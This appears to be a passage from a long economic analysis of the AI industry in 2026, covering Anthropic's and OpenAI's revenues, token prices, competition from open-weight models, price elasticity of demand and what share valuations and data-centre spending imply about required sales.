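Lower prices explain a small part of this. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced the increase by about $600 million, from about $6 billion. Mowshowitz blames the products, saying that customers disliked several versions of Claude Opus, some worried about how Anthropic stores data from its Fable model, and OpenAI's competing models impressed people. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. If he is right that quality was the main cause, better models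 from rivals can hurt a lab's revenue even when its own models haven't got worse.

Operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion over the same three months. Anthropic attributes its operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made about $1.4 billion. The short-term computing is a more serious problem because it cost 29 cents per dollar of revenue, at prices well above those in the company's multi-year contracts. Longer contracts would reduce that cost, and Anthropic has committed to about $900 billion of future purchases and leases, mostly for computing.

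### Run-rate revenue

AI companies often announce a run rate, which converts recent sales into a yearly amount. Anthropic calculates it as

run rate = 13 × usage fees in the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription fees.

Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $81 billion on October 31, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). Multiplying its third-quarter revenue by four gives only $68 billion. The run rate is higher because it annualizes sales from the last four weeks, while the quarterly figure averages sales over three months, and Anthropic is growing fast. Anthropic has not had $81 billion in revenue in any twelve months. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026).

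Run rates help show where growth is heading. Ehsan calculates that Anthropic's was about $71 billion at the end of September, only 5% above the third-quarter average. The September window is centered about a month later than the quarter, so if the two measures are comparable, sales were growing by about 5% a month in late summer. In October they grew by 14%, a pace that would add up to 48% over three months, almost exactly the third quarter's growth. This supports Mowshowitz's expectation of a recovery, although a single strong month multiplied by 13 is weak evidence. Anthropic warns that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

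Some of the revenue may also disappear for reasons unrelated to demand. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies. That is roughly $2 billion on nine months of sales.

### Gross and net sales

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where companies can buy Claude on their existing cloud bill. The cloud provider keeps part of the price. Anthropic reports the full price as revenue and the provider's part as a cost (gross reporting), while OpenAI reports only what it receives (net reporting). Semafor reports that when a customer spends $1 on tokens through a cloud partner, Anthropic counts $1 as revenue and OpenAI counts the 20 cents it receives.

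Both methods can be legitimate. The choice depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Anthropic considers itself the seller in each transaction, with the cloud provider as its agent. Two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions based on the details of their contracts.

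The choice between gross and net reporting changes revenue but not profit in dollars, so it affects every ratio that includes revenue. If cloud providers kept 20% of the price on half of Anthropic's sales, net reporting would lower its second-quarter revenue from $11.6 billion to $10.4 billion and its revenue per dollar of computing from 2.08 to about 1.9. The adjusted margin would rise from 19% to 21%, because the same profit would be divided by less revenue. The reporting method also affects comparisons between labs. Semafor's source estimated that reporting gross would add up to $8 billion a year to OpenAI's revenue. Axios put the revenue gap between the two companies at $25 billion in September 2026, which is too large for accounting alone to explain.

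Gross revenue is the better figure to compare with the required revenue because it includes everything customers pay, and the share that the cloud provider keeps can also help pay for data centres.

### What customers buy

About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue, or $13.1 billion, came from businesses paying for the tokens they used. The other $3.2 billion came from subscriptions. Kahn names computer coding and accounting among the main business uses.

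Companies that charge for AI by usage earn the most from work in which a model processes a lot of text. At the $1.75 per million tokens that Morgan Stanley assumed, a customer-support reply that takes 3,000 tokens brings in half a cent. A coding agent that reads a large program, makes changes, runs tests and tries again might process five million tokens, which would bring in about $8.75, as much as nearly 1,700 support replies. Token counts vary enormously from job to job, but EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic's agents use more computing than its other products. Coding therefore probably brings in much more than 16% of revenue, although only 16% of workplace AI users told Gallup that they use AI for coding. Automated customer support can be very valuable to the company that uses it but bring in very little revenue to cover the cost of a data centre.

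Consumers pay mostly through subscriptions, at a fixed price regardless of use. It would take 1.3 billion subscribers paying $20 a month, or $240 a year, to bring in the $320 billion required for a single year's data centres. Search engines and social networks can earn money from AI through advertising instead. Anthropic has no plan to sell advertisements, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026), so its revenue has to come from people and companies that pay for the product.

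The number of customers that had spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous twelve months grew from about 950 in September 2025 to more than 11,900 in September 2026. Of these, more than 1,900 had spent at least $1 million, and about 250 had spent at least $10 million. But just five customers brought in about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026, or $8.3 billion, an average of about $1.7 billion each. If any of them are software companies that build Claude into their own products, their spending also depends on whether their customers keep paying.

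Most of the growth seems to have come from existing customers. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Total revenue in the third quarter was about 12 times that of a year earlier, so if the two figures are comparable, those older customers would account for nearly three-quarters of it. Such a large increase in spending suggests that customers find the product useful, although fear of falling behind can also drive spending.

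Customers are under contract to continue only a small part of this spending. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it had earned in the previous three months. It has begun offering cheaper tokens to companies that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

### OpenAI and the cloud companies

OpenAI had $13.07 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. These figures come from audited accounts that leaked to the press, as described in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. OpenAI spent about $2.60 for each dollar of revenue, compared with $1.03 for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026.

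The two periods are too far apart for a fair comparison. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had an operating loss of $2.1 billion on revenue of $1.16 billion, so it spent about $2.80 for each dollar it earned, slightly more than OpenAI did. A year later it was close to breaking even. OpenAI may have improved just as much since 2025, or it may have spent its extra revenue on more computing.

If the $25 billion gap Axios reported compares run rates, and Anthropic's run rate was somewhat below $71 billion in early September, OpenAI's was probably about $40 billion to $45 billion.

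The cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft earn money from AI by renting computing to Anthropic, reselling its models and offering competing products. Ehsan reports that Amazon's cloud revenue rose by 39% to $45.98 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and that Google's cloud revenue grew by 103%. Demand for AI is surely a large part of this, but not all of it, and Amazon doesn't disclose how much came from Anthropic. Adding these totals to the labs' revenue would greatly overstate what customers pay for AI.

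### Counting the same dollar twice

Suppose a company pays Anthropic $100 to use Claude, and Anthropic pays $48 of that to a cloud provider for computing. Anthropic spent that share of its revenue on computing in the second quarter. Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and the provider reports $48, for a total of $148, although the company paid only $100. Adding the chip maker's sales to the provider would count some of the money a third time.

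Circular deals also inflate the total by adding sales that no customer paid for. Subtracting what labs pay cloud providers corrects both errors, but only the circular sales cast doubt on whether there is enough demand.

OpenAI's 2025 accounts show that investors can end up paying part of a lab's computing bill. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs, or about $16 billion to $17 billion, went to Microsoft. Customers paid OpenAI only $13 billion, so even if all of that had gone to Microsoft, it would have needed several billion more from investors, before paying staff and other suppliers.

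Anthropic's 2026 accounts look much healthier. Its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of the year, so its customers as a whole covered its computing bill. Mowshowitz notes that the company has raised about $141 billion and still has about $131 billion, which implies that it has used only about $10 billion of investors' money since it was founded. Most of what it has paid cloud providers must therefore have come from customers. That could change as its purchase commitments fall due.

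Amazon's results also suggest that its cloud has many growing customers besides AI labs, though the comparison is rough. Its cloud revenue was about $12.9 billion higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Anthropic's computing bill from all its suppliers was $5.6 billion in the second quarter, which would have covered less than half of that increase even if it had all gone to Amazon. Anthropic's bill was higher in the third quarter, and other labs also rent from Amazon, so labs could still account for a large part of the increase.

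Circular investments can distort profits more than they distort sales. Amazon's net income in the second quarter included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from the rising value of its stake in Anthropic. The same rise in value produced much of Anthropic's large loss. Neither the gain nor that part of the loss came from sales to customers, and such gains can turn into losses. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in the third quarter while its cloud business was growing quickly. An assessment of whether the cloud giants earn enough from AI should exclude these gains and losses.

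### How far sales are from the required revenue

Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion and OpenAI's of perhaps $40 billion to $45 billion total about $125 billion a year. This total counts each customer's dollar once, because it leaves out what the labs pay cloud providers. Reporting OpenAI's sales gross might add as much as $8 billion.

The payback calculation gives about $320 billion of required revenue a year for the data centres that the cloud giants are paying for in 2026, or about $240 billion if only three-quarters of the spending is for AI. By the same method, the $416 billion that the largest operators spent in 2025 requires $180 billion a year, or about $140 billion for the AI part. The two years of spending together require between $380 billion and $500 billion a year, and the two labs bring in between a quarter and a third of that.

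The comparison is too harsh in some ways. It leaves out smaller labs, companies that rent chips to run their own models, and AI products from Google, Microsoft and Meta. Many of the data centres that companies are paying for in 2026 also haven't opened yet, so they can't bring in revenue.

In another way, the payback calculation is too lenient, because it assumes that 60 cents of each dollar of sales goes to the owners of the data centres. Anthropic spent 48 cents of each dollar on computing in the second quarter, and that also has to cover electricity and repairs. If only 48 cents reached the owners, one year's data centres would need about $400 billion of revenue a year, not $320 billion. A high margin benefits a lab's shareholders but leaves less of each sale to pay for the buildings and chips.

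Growth will matter more than any of these adjustments. Sales have to quadruple to get from $125 billion to $500 billion. At Anthropic's summer growth rate of 47% a quarter, that would take about 11 months. At 10% a quarter, which would be very fast for most companies, it would take more than three and a half years. By then, the chips bought in 2026 would be well over halfway through a five-year life.

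## When will a cheaper model do, and who then keeps the money?

To earn the revenue that the data centres require, AI companies have to sell more tokens or charge more for each one. How much they can charge depends on the customer's alternative, which is increasingly a cheaper model. This may be a mid-tier model, which a lab sells alongside its best one, or an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run it.

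### Choosing between two models

The "good enough" formula can also compare two models. If a person can do a task for h, trying a model first costs c + r + (1 − p) × h on average, where c is the price of the model run, r is the cost of checking and p is the share of results that pass. For example, a frontier model might cost $3 per task and pass 90% of the time, while a cheap model costs 10 cents and passes 80% of the time.

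| Task | Frontier model | Cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| $50 by hand, $10 to check | $3 + $10 + $5 = $18.00 | $0.10 + $10 + $10 = $20.10 |
| $10 by hand, $1 to check | $3 + $1 + $1 = $5.00 | $0.10 + $1 + $2 = $3.10 |

When both models' results cost the same to check, r cancels out. The frontier model (F) is then the better buy than the cheap one (C) exactly when

c_F − c_C < (p_F − p_C) × h.

In the example, the better model costs $2.90 more per task and passes ten more tasks per hundred, so it's worth using only if a task costs more than $29 to do by hand. If both models' pass rates rose by five points, the threshold would still be $29, because it depends only on the differences between the models.

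A company can't choose between two models by their pass rates alone, because errors that the checker misses can reverse the result. On the $10 task, the cheap model is ahead by $1.90. If it makes two more undetected errors per hundred tasks than the frontier model, it loses that lead once each error costs more than $95 to fix. A stronger model can also be the riskier one if its mistakes look more convincing. On the $50 task, the frontier model is ahead by $2.10, but one extra undetected error per hundred tasks would cancel that lead if each error cost $210 to fix.

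A customer can also use both models, sending only the cheap model's failures to the frontier model. Suppose the frontier model gets right everything that the cheap one does, so that it rescues half of the cheap model's failures. The $50 task then costs

$0.10 + $10 + 0.2 × ($3 + $10 + 0.5 × $50) = $17.70,

and the $10 task costs $2.90. Both are slightly cheaper than using either model alone. The customer gains only 30 cents on the $50 task, but the frontier lab now sells its model on one task in five, so its revenue falls from $3 to 60 cents per task.

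Software increasingly chooses the model for the customer. In *Edition 15* of his newsletter, the industry analyst Nick Patience (2026) describes a Google agent that picks between Gemini and Anthropic's Claude for each job according to quality and cost. Microsoft has released a small model that only routes requests to other models. Patience argues that whoever chooses the model owns the relationship with the customer.

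### What tokens cost in 2026

The thirtyfold price difference in the example is realistic. The table shows summer 2026 prices from Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) and Tunguz's *There's not enough AI*.

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest | $0.20 | $1.20 |
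| GPT-5.6 Terra, the mid-tier version | $2 | $12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | $25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | $50 |

Sol's price was promotional, and OpenAI guaranteed it only until November 21. Output from Fable 5 cost about 40 times as much as output from Luna.

Top models have become more expensive, while the price of any fixed level of quality has fallen sharply. Fable 5 came out at twice the price of Opus 5, and Tunguz notes that the price of Google's flagship Gemini model rose from $1.50 to $12. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices fell roughly 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years.

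Buyers moved to better models rather than just keeping the savings. Throughout 2025 they paid an average of about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens, with no clear downward trend. Over the year, the score of the model behind the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on a benchmark index that runs from 0 to 1.

OpenRouter runs a marketplace where developers can reach models from dozens of labs through one connection. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the average price per token there fell 84% between early January and late November 2026. Some of this fall reflects a change in what people buy. An agent sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step, and providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored. An ordinary input token costs nearly eight times as much as a stored one, and an output token costs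 28 times as much as a stored one. By October, input made up 99% of agents' tokens. The price of comparable work therefore fell by less than 84%.

An agent's bill can still be large because it uses many tokens. In October, the average agent conversation on OpenRouter had 112 turns, and the average request carried 86,200 tokens. If each turn is one request, that is nearly ten million tokens per conversation, which would have cost almost $10 at the average price for agent use in early January and about $1.20 at the average price in November.

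Competition explains part of the decline in prices. According to Du, price cuts were driven mainly by technology until May 2024 and by competition after that. The Herfindahl index, a measure of market concentration that equals 10,000 for a monopoly, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, which is like going from about two equal sellers to about five. According to OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026), the number of developers offering the best available combination of quality and price rose from two to eight over three years, and each typically stayed in that group for only a few months.

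### How close the cheap models are

In 2025, open-weight models were close to the frontier and far cheaper, but were used much less. *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) examines how much value organisations lose by overlooking them. According to MIT Sloan, Nagle's paper with Daniel Yue found that open models reached about 90% of the performance of closed models at release, quickly closed the gap, and cost 87% less to run. Closed models still handled nearly 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter.

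Demirer and colleagues found the same price difference by comparing 152 models and adjusting for benchmark scores, the length of text each model could handle and other features. They suggest that customers may have stayed with closed models because benchmarks miss real differences in quality, or because they distrust open models over privacy, brand or customer support. Customers were right to pay more if the first explanation holds, but if the second does, they were overpaying and the labs' revenue depended partly on distrust that could fade.

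Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. OpenRouter attributes this to open models becoming good enough to work as agents, which only a few labs' models could do in January and February 2026. Better quality therefore drove much of the shift that low prices alone had not produced in 2025, so at least some of customers' earlier reluctance to switch was probably justified.

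This also gives a rough idea of how far open models trail. Thompson, whose article on the cost of AI comes up below, dates the start of the agent boom to the end of 2025. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, reports that Chinese open models grew from a small fraction of the platform's use in March to over half by July. Open models were therefore probably three to nine months behind for the work that developers give to agents. The gap on benchmarks is small. NeuronFeed, reporting on a Mozilla study, puts the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, at 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 61 for the then leader, Claude Opus 5. But benchmarks may understate the gap, because, as Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues, public tests don't measure many of the frontier models' most impressive advantages.

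A frontier lab's mid-tier model can be as new as its best one, since OpenAI launched Luna, Terra and Sol on the same day. Buyers choosing between them pay for a difference in ability, and most pay for less than the maximum. At the end of 2025, nine in ten tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored about 0.6 or lower on the index used by Demirer and colleagues, while the best model scored over 0.7. Programmers used models with an average score of 0.51, and translators used models averaging 0.32. People writing for search engines paid $1.40 per million input tokens, and translators paid 17 cents. Lawyers paid only 16 cents, so buyers don't reliably pay more for work where mistakes can be expensive.

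In November 2026, closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the money customers spent on OpenRouter, with about a quarter of the tokens. On average, a closed-model token therefore brought in roughly eight or nine times as much as an open-model token. Customers spent most of their budget on the minority of work for which they wanted a better model.

OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers and young companies, so the rest of the economy may look different. Kulp's *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (2026) reports that Scott Likens of the consulting firm PwC said in August 2026 that he didn't yet see open-weight models in use at scale, although clients constantly asked about them. Some very large users have already moved. *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, draws on Financial Times reporting and says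 that the American telecoms company AT&T runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and aims for 70% within a year. AT&T processes about 45 billion tokens a day, so a price cut of $1 per million tokens would save it over $16 million a year.

The dating app Tinder expected in January to spend about $1 million on AI over the year, but by July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year. Its technology chief, Vinay Kuruvila, said that frontier models such as OpenAI's Astra and Claude Fable were already capable enough for about 90% of the company's tasks. Tinder has begun to move some requests from ordinary users to open models. If open models become as capable as those two, Tinder will need something better for only about a tenth of its tasks.

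### The backlash over AI bills

Tinder was one of many companies shocked by their AI spending in 2026. *The AI Boom Has Entered Its 'Wait, Is This Worth It?' Era* (Thompson, 2026) quotes an economist at the payments company Ramp who found that the average business was spending 13 times as much on AI tokens as in January 2025. A typical agent job uses about 96,000 tokens before it produces an answer. Some employers drove spending up further by treating token use as a measure of productivity. Meta, for example, ranked employees by how many tokens they used, which people in the industry called "tokenmaxxing".

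Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* reports that Uber used up its annual budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in four months and then capped what employees could spend. An Uber executive called the spending "harder to justify" because the company saw no clear link between token use and more useful features for customers. Amazon shut down an internal leaderboard of token use after employees ran throwaway tasks to raise their rank. GitHub began billing for its coding assistant, Copilot, by usage, which showed heavy users what their work cost.

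The "good enough" formula explains why these bills produced so little. Nobody would have paid a person to do a throwaway task on a leaderboard, so the task has no value to compare with its cost. Under a fixed monthly subscription, another run costs nothing extra, so an employee can reasonably try a model on work that barely needs doing. When each run is billed, the employee has a reason to ask whether it is worth $3.

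The evidence suggests that companies paid for a lot of low-value work and often used an expensive model for it. It doesn't support the critics' broader view that the backlash showed AI itself had disappointed. Thompson thinks companies are going through a normal cycle of spending too little, then too much, then cutting back too far. But the engineering analytics firm Faros AI found that code churn, which compares lines deleted with lines added, rose by over 800% where AI use was high. Companies evidently used some of their tokens to write code that people soon threw away.

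OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, argues in *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) that the price per token is misleading. She recommends dividing the full cost of the work, including review, retries and rework, by the number of tasks that meet the required standard. A model with a higher price per token can be cheaper by this measure if it gets the answer right the first time.

Friar's argument is correct for the $50 task above, where the frontier model costs $18 and the cheap one $20.10, but only if the company redoes failed tasks. If it abandons them, the frontier model costs ($3 + $10) / 0.9 = $14.44 per success and the cheap one ($0.10 + $10) / 0.8 = $12.63. On the $10 task, the cheap model costs less even with rework included. Companies such as AT&T that process billions of tokens a day probably have many tasks like that.

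OpenAI's evidence also doesn't show whether a much cheaper model would do, which is the question that worried customers. Friar reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.7% on a test of long software engineering tasks, compared with 69.9% for Claude Fable 5, at an estimated cost 36.2% lower. That is a good reason to prefer Sol to Fable 5, but both are frontier models.

Thirteen days after Friar's article, OpenAI cut the price of Luna by about 80% and Terra by 20%. Axios cites pressure from Chinese open-weight models, while OpenAI points to lower costs. OpenAI says improvements to low-level chip code cut serving costs by 20% and other experiments made token generation over 15% more efficient. Together these would reduce costs by about 30%, enough to explain Terra's price cut but not Luna's. OpenAI may have found further savings or accepted a smaller margin on Luna to keep customers.

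### How a cheaper rival limits what a lab can charge

People who say that current models are good enough usually mean it as an argument for the investment. But if cheaper models are also good enough, customers can keep most of the savings. The comparison between two models shows how little a lab may be able to charge. On the $50 task, a customer with access to the 10-cent model will pay at most

$0.10 + (0.9 − 0.8) × $50 = $5.10

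for the frontier model. If the cheap model improves until it passes 88% of the time, that limit falls to $1.10. The frontier model hasn't got any worse, but at $3 it would lose the customer.

The office tasks in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark give a similar result. If manual work were the only alternative, GPT-5 would be worth up to about $55 a task. If the customer could also use OpenAI's earlier model o3, which won 35.2% of its comparisons while GPT-5 won 39.0%, GPT-5 would be worth at most about $14.50 a task. OpenAI owns o3 and could withdraw it or raise its price, but it couldn't do either to an open-weight model of the same quality.

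Patience therefore argues that open-weight models can set the price without winning market share, as long as customers are able to switch to them. In October 2026, Meta released the closed model Muse Wonder and, three days later, the weights of the slightly less ambitious Muse Spark Open. Patience expects the free model to be good enough for many of the buyers Meta would need for the paid one.

Open-weight models also hold down the margins of companies that host them. Any company with enough chips can run one, and in late 2025 at least ten hosts were selling each of 14 open models. Weighted by use, prices changed in 10.5% of weeks for open models and 0.9% for closed ones. Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing to serve its customers in the first half of 2026. Open models sell for about 13 cents for each dollar charged for a comparable closed model. If both need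 similar computing, the open price roughly covers the cost of running the model and leaves nothing to train the next one.

Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, connects this to an older idea in economics that the inventor of a productive technology may earn little from it if other firms control what customers need to use it, such as manufacturing capacity or distribution. In AI, a phone company or a maker of office software could choose the cheapest adequate model and keep the savings. Intermediaries may not do much better, however. Asplund estimates that OpenRouter earned about 60% less per token as its customers moved to Chinese open models, although token volume nearly tripled.

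Frontier labs still have some protection from cheaper models. Demand for computing has exceeded supply, so the labs face little pressure to cut the price of their best models. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expected the shortage to last through 2027. Customers also used to switch models less than might be expected with so many rivals. In data from Microsoft's cloud, more than half of firms used a single model in any given month of mid-2025, and most of the others used one model for over 90% of their work. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, it drew almost all its customers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and hardly affected the use of other labs' models.

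The newsletter Interconnects predicts that frontier labs will become an oligopoly like today's cloud market, selling a product that is very hard to copy. It also predicts that open models will create more value overall, but that many companies will share the revenue. An oligopoly is consistent with spending on OpenRouter, where closed models still bring in most of the money. The oligopoly will last only if there is always work that cheaper models can't do.

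Followers may also rely on the labs they undercut. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets a developer copy some of the results of expensive research. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, argues that if the reports of distillation are true, closed labs have been paying for most of the development of open models. Open models might then improve more slowly if the frontier labs could no longer afford to lead. Interconnects also considers distillation harder now because so much of an agent's ability comes from practice environments, which a lab can keep secret.

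### Do lower prices raise total revenue?

Investors often reply that lower prices will make customers use so much more AI that total spending will rise. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, sees this Jevons paradox in AI because the price of a token has fallen more than 90% since 2023, while an index of token spending has doubled since late 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

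The index is weaker evidence than it seems. Citadel Securities describes it as a measure of the price and mix of tokens used, so it can rise because customers choose more expensive models, even if they buy no more tokens. Citadel also notes that the index has recently declined, possibly because buyers have shifted to cheaper models.

A more direct test is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the price falls by a factor of m and the elasticity is ε, use grows by a factor of m^ε and revenue changes by a factor of m^(ε − 1). Revenue therefore rises only if the elasticity is above one. For a tenfold price cut:

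| Elasticity | Tokens sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 times as many | 40% of the old level |
| 1.0 | 10 times as many | unchanged |
| 1.1 | 12.6 times as many | 26% higher |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | 3.2 times as high |

Across all models in its 2025 data, OpenRouter found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more use, according to BestHub's *What 1,000 Trillion Tokens Reveal About the Rise of Open‑Source LLMs*. That would be an elasticity of under 0.1, but elasticity is hard to measure because better models cost more and also attract more use, so the comparison mixes the effects of price and quality.

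Demirer and colleagues solved much of this problem by comparing hosts that sell the same open model at different prices. They also adjusted for speed, each host's usual popularity and anything that affected a model's use on a particular day. They estimated an elasticity of 1.11, compared with 0.55 when they ignored differences between models. At 1.11, a host that halves its price would increase its revenue by about 8%. But much of its new business would come from other hosts of the same model, so the elasticity of the whole market must be lower, and probably below one. OpenRouter also steers some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, which makes customers look more sensitive to price than they are.

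These are short-run estimates. A firm that sees a lower price today may need a year to redesign its work around AI, so demand could respond much more over several years. Demirer and colleagues do not rule this out.

In a larger experiment, OpenAI discounted Terra and Luna through OpenRouter from July 27 to August 14, 2026, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. For most of that time, customers paid 60% less for Terra and 90% less for Luna than at launch.

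| | Price cut | Growth in tokens | Implied change in spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 60% | 5.6 times | 2.2 times | 1.9 |
| Luna | 90% | 13.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 |

The last two columns follow from the first two and probably overstate the effect of price, because the models had been on sale for less than three weeks when the discounts began, and new models gain users anyway. Sol wasn't discounted and its use rose by only 11%, which suggests that most of the increase in Terra and Luna use came from the price cuts. But after the discounts ended and prices roughly doubled, customers used 1.38 times as many Terra and Luna tokens as during the promotion. Price can't explain that further increase, though some customers who came for the discount may have grown used to the models.

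OpenRouter calculates that about three-quarters of the market share Terra and Luna gained came from rival labs. Shares add up to 100%, so when some labs gain share others must lose it, even if all of them sell more. Most labs' token volumes did rise, so some of the additional use was probably new, but a lab that gains customers from its rivals adds nothing to the industry's revenue.

On OpenRouter, the price per token fell 84% over the whole of 2026, paid tokens grew 52-fold and spending grew 8.4-fold. With an elasticity of 1.1, the price cut alone would have multiplied tokens by about 7.4 and spending by only 1.2, so something else must have multiplied both by about seven. The figures are therefore weaker support for the Jevons paradox than they appear. Agents improved greatly during the year, and new customers joined the platform, some of whom may previously have bought directly from the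 labs. Since early October, spending has no longer kept pace with the growth in tokens.

Lower prices alone therefore can't bring in the revenue the data centres require. The two labs' sales may have to quadruple, and at an elasticity of 1.1, prices would have to fall to one millionth of their current level to achieve that. At an elasticity below one, every price cut reduces revenue. Sales can still quadruple, but only if customers find more valuable things to do with AI or more companies adopt it.

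### What a price war would mean for data centres

The effect on data centres depends on why prices fall. A lab might sell $100 of tokens and spend $50 on computing. It could then halve its price either because each token needs half the computing or because competition forces it to give up its margin.

| Reason the price halves | Elasticity | Customers pay | Data-centre owners get | The lab keeps |
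|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | – | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| Tokens need half the computing | 0.6 | $76 | $38 | $38 |
| Tokens need half the computing | 1.1 | $107 | $54 | $54 |
| The lab gives up its margin | 0.6 | $76 | $76 | $0 |
| The lab gives up its margin | 1.1 | $107 | $107 | $0 |

If labs cut prices by accepting lower margins, whoever owns the chips gains, at least at first. Customers use more tokens, each token needs as much computing as before, and the labs pay for it. This gain lasts only as long as investors fund the labs' training, because the labs have no money left from sales to pay for it. If prices fall because of efficiency, data-centre owners gain only when the price elasticity of demand is above one, and the measured values are too close to one to count on that.

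A customer's move to an open-weight model can also reduce the data-centre owner's revenue. Anthropic spent 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing in the second quarter of 2026, including computing for training. If a customer moves $1 of work from Anthropic to an open model that costs 87% less, the customer pays 13 cents. Even if the model's host passes all 13 cents on to the data-centre owner, the owner receives 35 cents less once Anthropic cuts its computing to match its lower sales. The customer would have to use about 3.7 times as many tokens to make up the difference.

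Customers could plausibly do that. Peterson cites OpenAI data showing that firms already using the business version of ChatGPT in June 2025 were generating roughly four times as many output tokens by March 2026. But those firms weren't responding to an 87% price cut, and some of them may have been tokenmaxxing. If data centres are full, customers want AI, but the owners also need each chip to earn enough, which is harder when tokens are cheap.

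## Do share prices assume much better models?

People who buy shares in AI companies are mostly paying for future profits. An analyst can work backwards from the share price to the sales a company would need to justify it, then compare that figure with current sales. This method, called a reverse valuation, doesn't show how good the models must be to bring in those sales.

### From a price to a sales figure

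Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after paying its costs, taxes and capital spending. Suppose a company reinvests everything until 2030, has free cash flow of F that year, and increases it by g a year from then on. Investors who want a return of r a year will value it at F / (r − g) at the start of 2030. If they pay V for it T years earlier, they need

F = V × (1 + r)^T × (r − g).

Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a research note from the data company PitchBook, applied this method to Anthropic's last private valuation of $965 billion. Fiegerman (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*, reported that valuation on June 1. Rolfes assumed that investors want a return of 12% a year and that growth settles at 3%. At 12% a year, $965 billion grows to about $1.44 trillion over the three and a half years to 2030, and 9% of that (12% minus 3%) is $130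 billion. Rolfes gives a range of $120 billion to $135 billion.

He then assumed that Anthropic's gross margin would be 40–50%, so computing would take 50 to 60 cents of each dollar of revenue, and that 30 to 35 cents would be left as free cash flow. Dividing the cash by that share gives $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030.

### Anthropic at its offer price

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19 at $83 a share, above its proposed range (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Reports of its market value differ because they count different numbers of shares. Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed $1.27 trillion at $96 a share, which implies about 13 billion shares. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) gives the fully diluted value, which also counts shares that employees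 and others have a right to receive later and implies about 18 billion shares. A reverse valuation should use the larger number, because all of those holders will share in the 2030 profits.

The table applies Rolfes's 12% and 3% to three valuations.

| Value of Anthropic | Free cash flow needed in 2030 | Revenue if 35% is free cash flow | Revenue if 30% is | Revenue if 20% is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
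| $965 billion, June | $130 billion | $370 billion | $430 billion | $650 billion |
| $1.5 trillion, offer price | $192 billion | $550 billion | $640 billion | $960 billion |
| $2.0 trillion, at $110 a share on December 1 | $255 billion | $730 billion | $850 billion | $1.3 trillion |

Anthropic's revenue run rate was $81 billion at the end of October. To reach $550 billion to $640 billion in 2030, its sales would have to grow by about 70–75% a year, or 14–15% a quarter, for more than three and a half years. Sales grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, so growth could slow a lot and still be fast enough. But Rolfes points out that no software company this large has sustained even the slower growth that the June valuation required.

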